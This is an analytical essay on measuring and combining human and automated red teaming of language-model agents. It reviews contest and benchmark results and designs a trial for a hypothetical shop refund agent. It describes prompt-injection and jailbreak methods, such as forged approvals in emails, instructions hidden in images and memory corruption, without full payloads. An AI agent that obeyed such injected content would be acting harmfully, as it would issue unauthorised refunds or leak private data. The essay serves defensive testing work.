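The data cover 400 days and contain 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but many users kept trying until they solved the challenge. Mulla and colleagues therefore also measured success by user–challenge pair, which groups all of one user's attempts at one challenge. Users who automated some or all of their work solved 69.5% of their challenges, compared with 47.6% for users who worked entirely by hand.

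Crucible's users chose which challenges to attempt and whether to automate. If the people who automated had picked easier challenges, that could explain the gap. As a rough check, manual users' success rates on each challenge can be averaged, weighted by the number of people who automated that challenge. The result is about 48%, almost the same as manual users' overall rate, so the choice of challenge explains very little of the gap.

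A bigger problem is that people chose for themselves whether to automate. People who can write an attack script probably know more about security than the average visitor, and those who bother to write one are probably more determined. Mulla and colleagues also point out a bias in the other direction. Someone who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to automate it, which means many of the easy wins count as manual.

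#### More attempts, or better ones?

Automated sessions also contained far more attempts. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The first figure can't be an average over all 868 automated sessions, because those sessions would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total for all sessions. Subtracting the attempts in manual sessions from that total leaves an average of about 72 per automated session.

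Nine times as many attempts could produce the whole gap, even if scripts were no better than people per attempt. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 15% in eight attempts and 77% in 72. These figures are only an illustration, because the real chance of success per attempt ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest.

The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation makes this harder to work out. They first labelled a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. A classifier then extended the labels, with the number of requests as its strongest signal, and two language models reviewed the likely cases.

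The label therefore partly measures persistence. A visitor who gives up after three tries counts as a manual failure, and many visitors were casual. Half the users made 18 attempts or fewer across the whole site, and 41.1% never solved anything. A script that succeeds on its fifth request may also count as a manual success. The language models' results differed too, with one flagging 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

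#### Mixed approaches

Of the 347 user–challenge pairs that involved automation, 187 also included manual sessions. Mulla and colleagues counted these mixed pairs as automated. This lowered automation's success rate, because purely automated pairs succeeded 76.9% of the time and mixed pairs 63.1%.

But it also credited automation with solutions that users may have found by hand. The percentages imply 241 solved pairs with some automation, about 118 of them mixed. If users found all 118 by hand, scripts solved only 123 of the 347, or 35%. That extreme is unlikely, but the published totals don't show which kind of session produced each solution.

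Crucible shows that users who automated solved more challenges. It doesn't show that the other users would have solved more if they had automated.

### How far the two studies disagree

Nasr and colleagues' 100% is the combined result of a crowd, while Crucible's 47.6% is an average over individual efforts. Crucible's table of challenges makes it possible to report both studies' results both ways.

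| Unit | AgentDojo: people | AgentDojo: program | Crucible: by hand | Crucible: with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets that anyone broke | 29 of 29 | 20 of 29, in one run | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Success of an individual attacker | 75% for the best of three, under 69% for the other two | 69% | 47.6% | 69.5% |

The crowd and the programs almost tied on Crucible, although there were about 6,280 manual user–challenge pairs and only 347 automated ones. On the individual measure, programs did better than most people in both studies. The results fit a pattern in which a program beats a typical individual, and a large enough crowd matches or beats a single run of a program.

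The studies don't show whether a program beats the best people. In the AgentDojo contest the best individual narrowly beat the program, and the Crucible results don't separate experts from beginners. The studies also used different target models. Many of Crucible's challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model at the time, while the contest used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. "Automation" on Crucible meant whatever scripts users wrote, while Nasr and colleagues used one carefully built search.

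### Newer attack programs

People had a much larger lead in an earlier study on the HarmBench benchmark. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reproduces a review of that study, which gives results for three defences. Against these defences, people succeeded 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of the time, while a combination of several automated attacks succeeded 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%.

Attack programs have improved since then. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the model succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a test against GPT-5.1, while people succeeded in 13%.

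The scenarios came from Gray Swan's 2025 contest on indirect prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) removed the human attacks and had models write new ones. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without practising on the target. It did much better when it could practise, and the GPT-Red model did better still. This is good evidence that a program can now outperform many human attackers on a fixed list of goals. The size of the advantage is unclear for three reasons.

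GPT-Red had access to more information than the contest's participants. Its tool for querying the target can return a full record of the agent's actions, the probabilities of the agent's words and feedback from judge models. The participants saw the conversation, the agent's response and, if they asked for it, a verdict.

The contest also included GPT-5.1 only for the second main round, and participants made fewer attempts against it than against any other model. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity across the contest, so the human result depends heavily on what a few people chose to attack.

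The 13% is also hard to reconcile with the contest data. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe a collection of successful attacks from the contest, with at most nine for each model in each scenario. It contains 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, so people must have broken at least 13 scenarios. That is about a third of the contest's 41 scenarios, and GPT-5.1 wasn't tested on all of them. The 13% may be an average over individual attacks, which would fit Wallace and colleagues' description of the comparison as one of average success rates, or it may cover only some of the scenarios. Success rates can differ widely depending on whether they count attempts or scenarios. In the contest, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but people broke 13 of its 37 scenarios at least once.

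Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may find kinds of attack that it would not try. OpenAI still uses human red teams alongside it.

A later test on GPT-5.6 is weak evidence of how well people would do against it, because nobody was writing new attacks on that model by hand. GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4%, and every human attack from the 2025 contest failed. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the human attacks had been written for other models.

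#### Programs differ as much as people do

The same attack program can perform differently depending on which model it uses. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a test of several attacker models against one target, Gemini 4 Argon. Each had 150 attempts and the same prepared library of strategies, and the more capable models were generally better attackers. A comparison between people and a program can therefore go out of date as soon as the program is given a newer model.

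Wallace and colleagues also compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks, running each attacker three times from a fresh start. They plotted successes against tokens used and showed the range across the three runs. The two attackers made similar progress on easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones. A single run, or an average over the ten tasks, could have hidden that difference.

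Few tests so far compare automated red teaming directly with human experts. Dreadnode has its own red-teaming agent, but a Dreadnode researcher said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that nobody had formally compared it with expert human operators. The researcher thought skilled people still did better at long chains of reasoning and at social engineering that depends on context. The agent also sometimes refused to build an attack because its underlying model classified the request as harmful.

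### A fair trial for the refund agent

The shop can avoid most of these problems because it can decide who attacks what. The numbers below are invented to show what a reasonable trial would involve.

The shop draws 40 of its 100 goals by lot for the trial, keeping the original mix of refunds, private data and order changes. The testers may practise on the other 60, and the program's developers may use them to tune it but must freeze it before the trial.

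**People.** The shop recruits four beginners, four experienced testers and four experts, grouped by their past work rather than their own opinion of their skill. It randomly assigns each tester 20 goals so that six people attack every goal, two from each group. Testers work on each assigned goal until they succeed or have made ten attempts. They may not skip hard goals or use leftover attempts on easy ones. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly gives competing automated attacks the same capabilities and the same number of queries.

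The program attacks each goal in six runs, each starting fresh, so the shop can compare one person with one run and six people with six runs. Each run continues to 200 attempts because extra attempts take little effort, but the main comparison uses only the first ten. The log records the exact attacker model and any attacks that model refused to write.

According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, people usually get a simple interface and rely on their own judgement, while attack agents get detailed descriptions of methods. Here, the human testers should receive any list of techniques in the program's instructions. Neither the testers nor the program sees the judge's verdicts or the shop's records during an attack. Testers get a fixed fee and the same bonus for every goal they reach, with nothing extra for short or clever emails.

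**Judging.** The shop judges every tester and every run blind, as usual, and by its single success criterion. In Gray Swan's contest, an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user as well as cause harm. Among attacks that made the more robust models take the harmful action, only about a quarter to a half also met the other requirements. If a trial applied such a rule only to people, its results would seriously understate their performance.

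Staff then run each successful attack five more times. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks from the contest often failed when repeated on the same model, so a success may partly be luck. Staff record the repeat results in a separate column and still count the original attack as having reached the goal.

If the shop also wants to know what a person can do with the program's help, it needs another group of assignments. Each tester would work on some goals by hand and on others with the program, and the shop would randomly assign the method for each goal. Random assignment avoids the problem on Crucible, where the users who automated may have been more skilled or persistent than those who didn't.

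The manual part of this trial takes up to 2,400 attempts. At six minutes each, that is 240 hours, or $48,000 at the shop's rate of $200 an hour. A smaller shop could use fewer attempts per goal, but cutting the number of goals would make the comparison much less certain.

#### Reading the results

Results should be available for each goal, because the totals don't show where the methods differ. Suppose the six testers and the six program runs produce this table, with ten attempts per person or run.

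| | At least one program run reached the goal | No program run reached it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one tester reached it | 14 goals | 9 goals |
| No tester reached it | 5 goals | 12 goals |

The testers reached 23 of the 40 goals and the program reached 19, a ten-point gap that could easily be due to chance. Only the 14 goals on which the methods differed help show which is better, and they split nine to five. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time. Even with 100 goals and a similar amount of disagreement, the shop could reliably detect only a gap of about 17 points or more. A trial of this size can show that one method is far better, but it can't rank two that are close.

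Testing both on the same targets can also give a rough conversion rate between program attempts and human attempts. Suppose an average expert reaches 30% of the assigned goals in ten attempts per goal, and an average program run needs 80. The next time the shop runs only the program, its result after 80 attempts per goal roughly indicates what an average expert could do in ten. The shop should calculate a separate rate for beginners and check whether the rate for refunds also holds for private data.

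The exchange rate applies only to this agent and this version of the program. If the shop trains its agent to resist the program's successful emails, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's attacks, the program's success rate will fall, but human attackers may not find the agent any harder to fool. After such a change or an upgrade to the attacker model, the shop has to bring some of the testers back to measure the rate again.

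Public contests could be a way to share the cost. The contest that Wallace and colleagues used is now a recurring event, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so organisers could enter programs in the same rounds as people. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation says it expects to advise on the design of future contests. The most useful change for calibration would be to assign some participants a fixed set of goals and a fixed number of attempts, and pay them to finish.

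## Arranging the methods in one sequence

In the shop's trial, the testers reached nine goals that the program missed, and the program reached five that the testers missed, so the shop would find more by using both. A sensible order would increase the total further, because one method can build on another's results. A program can search around a tester's unusual discovery, and a skilled person can try the goals that a program fails to reach.

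However, sharing finds makes success rates harder to interpret. If a program starts from the testers' best ideas, its success rate partly reflects their work, and if the team concentrates on goals that look breakable, the rate no longer describes the agent as a whole. The shop can avoid both problems by running a discovery track, in which the methods share everything, and a separate measurement track, for which it fixes the goals and budgets beforehand.

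### Why discovery can't also supply the rate

Suppose the shop could list 1,000 possible attack goals, and an attack program with a given budget can reach 100 of them, for a true success rate of 10%. Testers explore the agent for a week and pick 50 goals that look promising, perhaps because an early attempt nearly worked. The program reaches 30 of these, or 60%.

The 60% rate is for goals that the testers expected to break. Engineers then repair only what let the program reach those 30 goals.

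| | The 50 promising goals | All 1,000 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 30 reached (60%) | 100 reached (10%) |
| After the repair | 0 reached (0%) | 70 reached (7%) |

Before the repair, a random sample of 100 goals would have given an estimate of about 10%, plus or minus six points. That sample is too small to detect a three-point fall reliably, but nobody would have concluded from it that the problem was solved.

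Selection has a similar effect in real tests. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a system that pairs a harmful request with a jailbreak tactic, both gathered from the internet, and uses a language model to turn the pair into an attack. With random pairs, 8.8% of 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B succeeded, compared with 45.0% when a small learning program favoured pairs that resembled earlier successes. Both runs used the same target, attack-writing model and judge.

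The higher success rate increased variety only modestly. The learning program's 4,500 successes used 1,052 different requests, while the 876 random successes used 864. A more cautious version succeeded only 15.5% of the time, but its successes used 1,321 different requests, the most of the three. A team that wants to find many different weaknesses would choose the cautious version.

For the measurement track, the shop picks its goals at random before anyone attacks and hides them from the people who tune the attack programs and the engineers who repair the agent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also recommends registering the harm categories, the sampling plan and the decision rule in advance, so that nobody can reinterpret the results later. The tracks also need different stopping rules. A discovery team can reasonably spend another day on a goal it seems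 close to achieving, but extra attempts on such goals during measurement would inflate the success rate.

Discoveries can still influence measurement. The shop can add a new technique to the attack program before freezing it, provided the program has never been exposed to the sealed goals. It can also add a new type of harm to the list it draws the next sample from. When the list changes, the shop should run the old list once more alongside the new one. Otherwise, it may conclude that the agent has become safer when the list has only become harder.

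### The objection to scoring

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. One lesson in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark makes models easy to compare on a common dataset, but it covers only harms that someone has already defined. Red teamers also look for harms that have no test yet. In one operation, the team connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a spoken scam from start to finish. The operation was useful because it showed that someone could build such a system, and a percentage would have added little.

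Chouldechova and colleagues treat some red teaming as an "existence proof", which needs no success rate. Success rates can also distort the work, because testers judged by them have a reason to repeat attacks they know will succeed.

Having two tracks addresses much of this objection, because nobody has to score the discovery track. A severe finding can matter without being expressed as a rate. Microsoft divides the work similarly. Partner teams run the standard benchmarks for harmful content, while the red team looks for problems those benchmarks don't cover. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the red team's discoveries can inform new benchmarks.

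Kaur's analysis gives a reason to keep the scores as well. If a system fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a clean run of 520 independent prompts multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. Even one failure in 520 favours the lower rate, since a 1% rate would produce about five on average. A clean run can therefore be strong evidence about common failures, but it is almost worthless for rare ones. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 prompts would still pass a test of 100,000 prompts 37% of the time.

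The objection is still partly right. The measured rate always lags behind discovery, so the rate can be low even when a tester found a severe weakness yesterday. Some harms also have no agreed success criterion. For example, Microsoft's team tests how chatbots respond to people in distress, but was still developing guidelines with psychologists and doctors on which responses are acceptable. Having two tracks doesn't protect the discovery budget either. A manager who receives a percentage and descriptions of individual findings may decide to fund only the measurement, so the organization should set the two budgets separately.

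### The working order

The discovery track has eight steps. The sealed goals stay out of all of them until the team has finished the sixth.

| Step | Input | Record handed on | Stopping rule | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People explore freely | A copy of the system and the harms that worry its owner | Transcripts, including failed attempts, and the testers' instructions | The agreed hours, plus one extension if the last day brought a new kind of failure | The brief sends everyone to the same place |
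| 2. Staff write goals and seeds | The transcripts | Goals, listed apart from the techniques that reached them | Every find has a goal, or a written reason for having none | A goal that includes its own technique |
| 3. Language models expand the seeds | Goals and seeds | Prompts and replies, labelled by goal, seed and generating model | The agreed number of prompts, or mostly repeats | Thousands of near-copies |
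| 4. Programs search | All the goals and seeds | The attempt that first reached each goal, and the near misses | The same budget for every goal | Successes that only fool the judge |
| 5. Specialists test suspect parts | Patterns in the logs | The weak part, the access needed and a demonstration | A demonstration, or the end of the agreed time | Attention to the model alone |
| 6. People attack what is left | Goals that nobody has reached | Logs in the same form as before | Equal hours on each goal | Testers retrace the program's steps |
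| 7. Engineers repair | Successful attacks, grouped by cause | What changed, and which attacks the engineers saw | A fix for the cause that leaves ordinary requests working | A filter for the exact wording |
| 8. The team retests | The old and repaired versions | Results for both | A number of attempts set beforehand | One clean run taken as proof |

#### From a find to a goal

Manual red teaming comes first because people can start without a list. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend beginning with a possible harm and working backwards to how someone might cause it. Testers should also consider what the system can do. For example, a small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need extensive testing with encoded attacks. Microsoft's testers sometimes act as ordinary users, since systems also fail people who mean no harm.

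The exact instructions belong in the record because they affect the results. In an experiment with 22,500 attacks on five models, Feffer and colleagues adapted instructions from five real exercises and kept the attack program and the judge the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they named it with intermediate precision. Success rates were also higher when the instructions included examples, and lower when they explicitly defined the harm. The attackers were language models, so people may respond differently. Still, a team that rewrites its instructions between two rounds can't assume that a change in the results comes from the agent.

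Suppose a tester discovers that the agent pays a late refund when a customer pastes in what looks like a manager's earlier approval. Staff record a refund on an order past its return date as the attack goal, and the forged approval as the *seed*, or starting idea for further attacks. If they defined the goal as "get a refund with a forged approval", no other technique could reach it. When the two are recorded separately, other methods can be used to look for different routes to the refund, and the forged approval can be tried for other goals, such as changing a delivery address. The collection that Zymet and colleagues used also keeps requests and tactics in separate lists, with about 50,500 requests and 13,300 tactics.

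#### Expansion and search

A language model now rewrites the forged approval in other tones and languages and applies it to other goals. A person should read a sample early to check that the model isn't producing thousands of near-identical emails. The search program then works on every goal, including those without a promising seed, so that the search isn't limited to the testers' ideas.

In Chen and colleagues' tests on customer-management software, the attack agent typically needed two to five rounds of revision to succeed, and no single attack strategy dominated. These results suggest spending the budget on several short searches with different strategies instead of one long search. But the two-to-five range covers only the successes, so it is a poor guide to when a hard goal is safe to abandon. The shop might allow ten rounds with each of four strategies, then pass the unreached goals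 to people.

#### Suspect parts

Specialists can use the logs to decide where to look. If forged approvals work more often in attachments than in the text of an email, they should test more closely how the agent reads attachments. Microsoft's team found a similar weakness in a model that accepted both text and images. The model usually refused harmful instructions in the text but often complied when they appeared on an image.

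The vulnerability may also be in ordinary software. In another operation, Microsoft examined an application that processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could use a specially made video file to access the application's internal resources. A team that only sent prompts to the model would have missed this.

#### People on the remaining goals

Suppose the programs reach 70 of 100 goals and human testers then reach six of the remaining 30. The testers' 20% success rate doesn't show that people are weaker than programs, because the testers attempted only the goals the programs had failed to reach. At least half of the testers should start without seeing the programs' transcripts, since AI suggestions can narrow what people try.

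Kaur argues that an expert whose attack fails after a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial requires a fresh start, with another person or at least no memory of the first attack.

The value of a failed campaign depends on how often the same effort would break weak systems and how often it would break sound ones. In Kaur's illustration, the effort breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones, so one failure cuts the odds that the system is weak to a ninth of their previous value. If the effort also breaks 85% of sound systems, one failure cuts the odds only to two-thirds. The shop can estimate how often its testers break weak systems by giving them an older version of the agent with known weaknesses.

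After this step, the shop freezes its attack methods and runs them on the sealed goals to measure the success rate before the repair.

#### Repair and retest

At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams design the fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, because a fix can introduce new risks. In the video case, engineers updated the outdated tool and isolated it from the network, which limits the damage if someone finds another flaw. The shop could make its agent check approvals against the shop's records and cap the refunds the agent can issue without staff. A filter for the words "approved by" would stop the stored emails but miss paraphrases of them.

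The retest uses the shop's stored successful attacks, new variants that the engineers never saw, and a fresh set of sealed goals drawn in the same proportions. The same frozen methods attack both the old and the repaired versions of the agent. If the stored attacks no longer work on the old version either, the test is probably broken. After the retest, the shop can let its program adapt to the repaired agent, as real attackers would, and report that result separately.

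As with retesting a single attack, a few clean attempts prove little. By Kaur's figures, the shop needs 299 independent attempts without a failure to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. Near-copies provide less evidence. If 500 emails come from 20 templates and the results within each template have a correlation of only 0.1, they provide about as much information as 147 independent emails.

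### Existing frameworks

Several published frameworks already connect some of these steps. They have made more progress in sharing attacks between methods than in keeping measurement separate.

#### AutoRedTeamer

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two agents. One reads new research papers and turns promising attacks into code. The other chooses attacks for each test case, using a memory of how often each attack has succeeded, how many queries it took and which combinations worked. On 240 fixed requests from HarmBench, the system had an 82% success rate against Llama 3.1 70B, using about 14 queries per request. PAIR, the older search program, had a 60% success rate and used 26 queries per request. The figure of 14 excludes 82 queries that the system used to add attacks to its library.

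A memory that stores cost as well as success would help the shop choose between methods. But AutoRedTeamer can also write its own test cases from the names of risk categories, rewriting or replacing those that fail. In this mode, its success rate against Llama 3 8B was 90%, compared with 21% for a fixed set of human-curated prompts on the same categories. Better attacks probably explain part of the gap, and discarding the failures may explain another part. The 90% is therefore better treated as a discovery result, and the result on the 240 fixed requests is closer to a measurement of how often attacks succeed.

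The system combines AI-assisted and algorithmic red teaming, starting from a library of four attacks designed by people. It includes no live manual work. It also excludes targeted attacks on weights or training data, because in its threat model the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

#### Adaptive Instruction Composition

Zymet and colleagues use more human-written material, since people wrote many of the requests and tactics that their system recombines. A language model writes the attacks, and feedback guides the choice of the next request and tactic, so the system combines this human-written material with AI-assisted and algorithmic red teaming. It has no targeted tests, and no person examines the goals it fails to reach.

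It does include a separate measurement stage. Zymet and colleagues trained the learning program on other requests, then froze it and tested it on 400 requests from HarmBench. It succeeded on 93.4% of them against Llama 3 70B, with up to 150 attempts per request. The comparison has no result for random pairs with the same number of attempts. Since random pairs succeeded 8.8% of the time in the earlier test, they might also have succeeded on many of the 400 requests, so the 93.4% doesn't show how much the learning added.

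#### Dreadnode's agent

A person describes the objective to Dreadnode's agent in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the attacks, writes and runs the code, and sorts the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a test of the agent on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks on 68 goals, making 7,727 attempts, with a reported success rate of 85%.

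That 85% rate matches 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. In the same results, only 401 attacks (59.5%) are labeled as jailbreaks, with 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. A finding is apparently any response that the judge scored at 0.3 or more out of 1, and 152 findings scored below 0.5. The totals fit exactly if those 152 are refusals, which would mean the 85% rate counts them as successes. The rate is also a share of attacks, with about ten attacks per goal, so it can't be compared with a share of goals. The same model wrote the attacks and judged the responses.

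The agent combines AI-assisted and algorithmic red teaming. Its catalogue also contains targeted attacks, such as poisoned tools and backdoors, but the three-hour test covered only harmful and biased responses. People set the objectives and review the findings, but they don't write attacks. The software logs every prompt, response and verdict, and recalculates its totals when a reviewer corrects a label. This record may be the most useful part for a combined process.

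#### OWASP's eight phases

The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, divides a whole engagement into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, exploitation in the July draft ranges from jailbreaks to poisoned training data, and remediation includes turning successful attacks into tests that run after later changes.

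The manual's phases have room for all four kinds of red teaming, and it is the only one of these frameworks that covers the process from planning to repair. But the phases follow the stages of an attack, so a team has to decide for itself when to switch from people to programs and back. NeuralTrust places the metrics, including attack success rate, in the reporting phase, but a team that wants a comparable rate has to choose its sample and success criterion in the planning phase, before exploitation begins.

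The shop's plan also has a gap in the persistence phase, where testers check whether an attack outlasts one conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory. The shop restores its records after every attempt, which keeps attempts comparable but would erase that kind of damage. The shop needs a separate targeted test in which one customer attacks, nobody resets the agent, and another customer then makes an ordinary request.

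### How the sequence goes wrong over time

#### Old attacks and narrow repairs

A *regression set* is a stored set of past successful attacks that a team reruns after each change. It is good at catching old weaknesses that return, but Zhou and colleagues point out that fixed test sets can't adapt to new attacks. Stored attacks can also stop working for reasons unrelated to the agent's defenses. For example, an email about order 4471 will fail once the shop deletes that order, whether or not the agent has improved. Running the set on the old version of the agent, with the old records, shows which attacks are still valid tests.

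Engineers can also unintentionally fit a repair to the stored attacks. Suppose 100 stored emails all succeeded before a repair and only two do afterwards. If 30 of 100 emails built on a different technique still work, the agent has mostly learned to recognise the stored ones. Kaur recommends reporting the gap between results on known attacks and results on attack families that the developers never saw. The shop should therefore hold back whole techniques, because if it held back a random tenth of the forged approvals, the engineers would still have seen the rest.

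Attack programs can specialise too. Zhou and colleagues warn that AutoRedTeamer may find exploits that work on only one model. People who generalise from those results could get a false sense of security.

#### Attackers that refuse

Models used to write attacks sometimes refuse to do so, as Dreadnode found with its agent. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that well-aligned models refuse on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and biological or chemical weapons, which is why the Llama 4 Scout study used a Kimi model.

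When an attacking model refuses to pursue some goals, the target can look safer than it is. Suppose the attacking model reaches 40 of 100 goals, fails at 40 and refuses to attempt the other 20. A reported success rate of 40% counts the refusals as successful defences, while a rate of 50% leaves out the 20 goals that are probably the most dangerous. The team should record 40 goals reached, 40 missed and 20 untested, then give the untested goals to another model or to people.

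#### Loss of human skill

Automation may also harm the people on whom the first and sixth steps depend. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, compare red teaming with content moderation on online platforms, much of which companies automated to save money and handle more posts. Faster processing increased the pressure on moderators, and wrongly flagged posts could add to their workload. Zhang and colleagues fear that red teaming will develop in the same way, and that people will lose expertise and control over their work.

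Their argument relies on this parallel, since they did not measure whether red teamers lose skill. But the risk is plausible in a process like the shop's. When a program delivers hundreds of findings in an afternoon, people may spend their days deciding which ones are real. To do that well, they need to understand how attacks work, which they may have learned by attacking systems themselves.

Zhang and colleagues propose using automation to train people, for example with practice material that becomes gradually more disturbing, and to produce variations of experts' attacks. The shop can also reserve time for testers to attack without AI help. Once a year, it could have newly hired and experienced testers attack an old version of the agent that neither group has seen. If the experienced testers no longer do better than the new hires, the shop has an early warning that they have stopped learning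 how to attack from their daily work.

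## Merging the findings and estimating what was missed

Suppose the shop ends the discovery track with 1,000 successful attack emails, including some from every method. The engineers need to know how many separate weaknesses those emails exploit, and the managers want a rough estimate of how many weaknesses nobody found. Both numbers depend on which attacks the shop counts as the same.

### A thousand attacks, one weakness

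A search program might find that the agent accepts forged approvals and then generate 700 emails that exploit this. A single check against the shop's records would stop all of them. The emails form one *failure class*, a group of successful attacks that share a weakness.

Software testers know this problem from *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds automatically generated inputs to a program until it crashes. Fuzzing tools count "unique" crashes by rules of thumb, such as which parts of the code ran. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) checked these rules by grouping all the inputs that stopped causing a crash after the same repair and counting each group as one bug. A single bug could appear as about 500 unique crashes under one rule and about 46 under another. The second rule also merged different bugs, because about 16% of one bug's crash signatures matched another bug's.

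The shop has a similar choice of rules. The counts here are invented.

| Two attacks are the same if they share | Groups among 1,000 emails | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 620 | Each paraphrase looks like a new weakness |
| Technique, such as a forged approval | 85 | Several techniques may exploit one weakness, and one technique may exploit several |
| The component that failed, such as the attachment reader | 7 | Unrelated faults in one component look like a single fault |
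| The repair that stops them | 58 | A broad repair merges unrelated weaknesses |

Grouping findings by repair is usually the most useful, because it shows engineers how much work they have. *FuzzerAid* (2022) attributes two crashing inputs to the same bug if one minimal patch stops both crashes. A minimal patch is hard to make for a language model. Switching off the shop's refunds would put every refund attack in one class, and a round of safety training could stop hundreds of unrelated emails at once.

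The shop should therefore apply one narrow repair at a time to a copy of the agent and replay each stored attack several times, because the agent's replies vary. Some attacks will fail under either of two repairs, so staff need a rule for counting them. Until the repairs exist, staff have to group attacks by the repair they expect to make.

The number of failure classes can differ enormously between studies, so a count means little without the rule used to group the failures. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) compares three published collections of language-model errors, the largest with about 300,000 failures, and each uses between 8 and 20 named categories. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) reports 538 classes from only 1,033 possibly failed sessions with coding agents. The researchers had a language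 model describe each failure, then clustered the descriptions.

The same staff should group all the findings by one rule, without knowing which method produced each finding. A tester's written finding looks nothing like a program's log, so someone should first reduce both to a short description of the weakness and the harm. For each group, the team then records the severity, every method that found it, and the attempt on which each method first did so.

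### Varied attacks and covered harms

Papers on automated red teaming often report how diverse the attacks were. Zymet and colleagues count the different requests and calculate the average similarity in meaning between attacks. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, keeps an archive of attacks that differ in strategy, encoding and prompt length.

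Most of these measures describe the attacks rather than the weaknesses they exploit. A rhyming email and an angry one are very different texts, but if both rely on a forged approval, the shop has found only one weakness.

*Coverage* is the share of a list of harms for which at least one attack worked. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports coverage of six threat categories separately from the rate of finding unique vulnerabilities and from how much the attacks differ from known ones. A program can find many vulnerabilities and still have low coverage. Finding 40 different ways to get a refund covers only one of the shop's three types of harm, whereas three finds cover all of them if they obtain one refund, one address and one order change.

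A red team can cover every harm on its list and still miss harms that aren't on it. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) found examples of harms in a current open-weight model that English benchmarks missed but non-English prompts brought out. Gaikwad proposes bringing in evaluators who work in different settings from the developers.

Another problem with counting clusters of failures is that a model that fails more often supplies more failures to sort, so its count would tend to rise even if every model had the same weaknesses. *ProbeLLM* (2026) treats the cluster count as a sign of how diverse a model's failures are, but it also reports that models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864. To compare how varied two methods' findings are, the shop could draw 200 successes at random from each method and count the classes in each sample.

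### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond using a method called *capture-recapture*. In an example from *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015), they catch 41 frogs, mark them and let them go. A week later they catch 62, and six have marks. Since about a tenth of the second catch is marked, the original 41 are probably about a tenth of all the frogs, so the pond has roughly 424.

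It works the same way for weaknesses. Suppose people find 30 failure classes and programs find 40, and 12 of these are the same. Together they have found 30 + 40 − 12 = 58. People found 12 of the programs' 40 classes, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all the classes that exist, there are 100:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 30 × 40 / 12 = 100,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each method found and *m* is the number they share. This simple estimate tends to be too high when *m* is small. Chapman's version corrects for that:

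*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 31 × 41 / 13 − 1 ≈ 97.

So if the assumptions hold, about 40 classes remain undiscovered. Even then the estimate is rough, and a standard 95% interval for the total number of classes is about 75 to 145.

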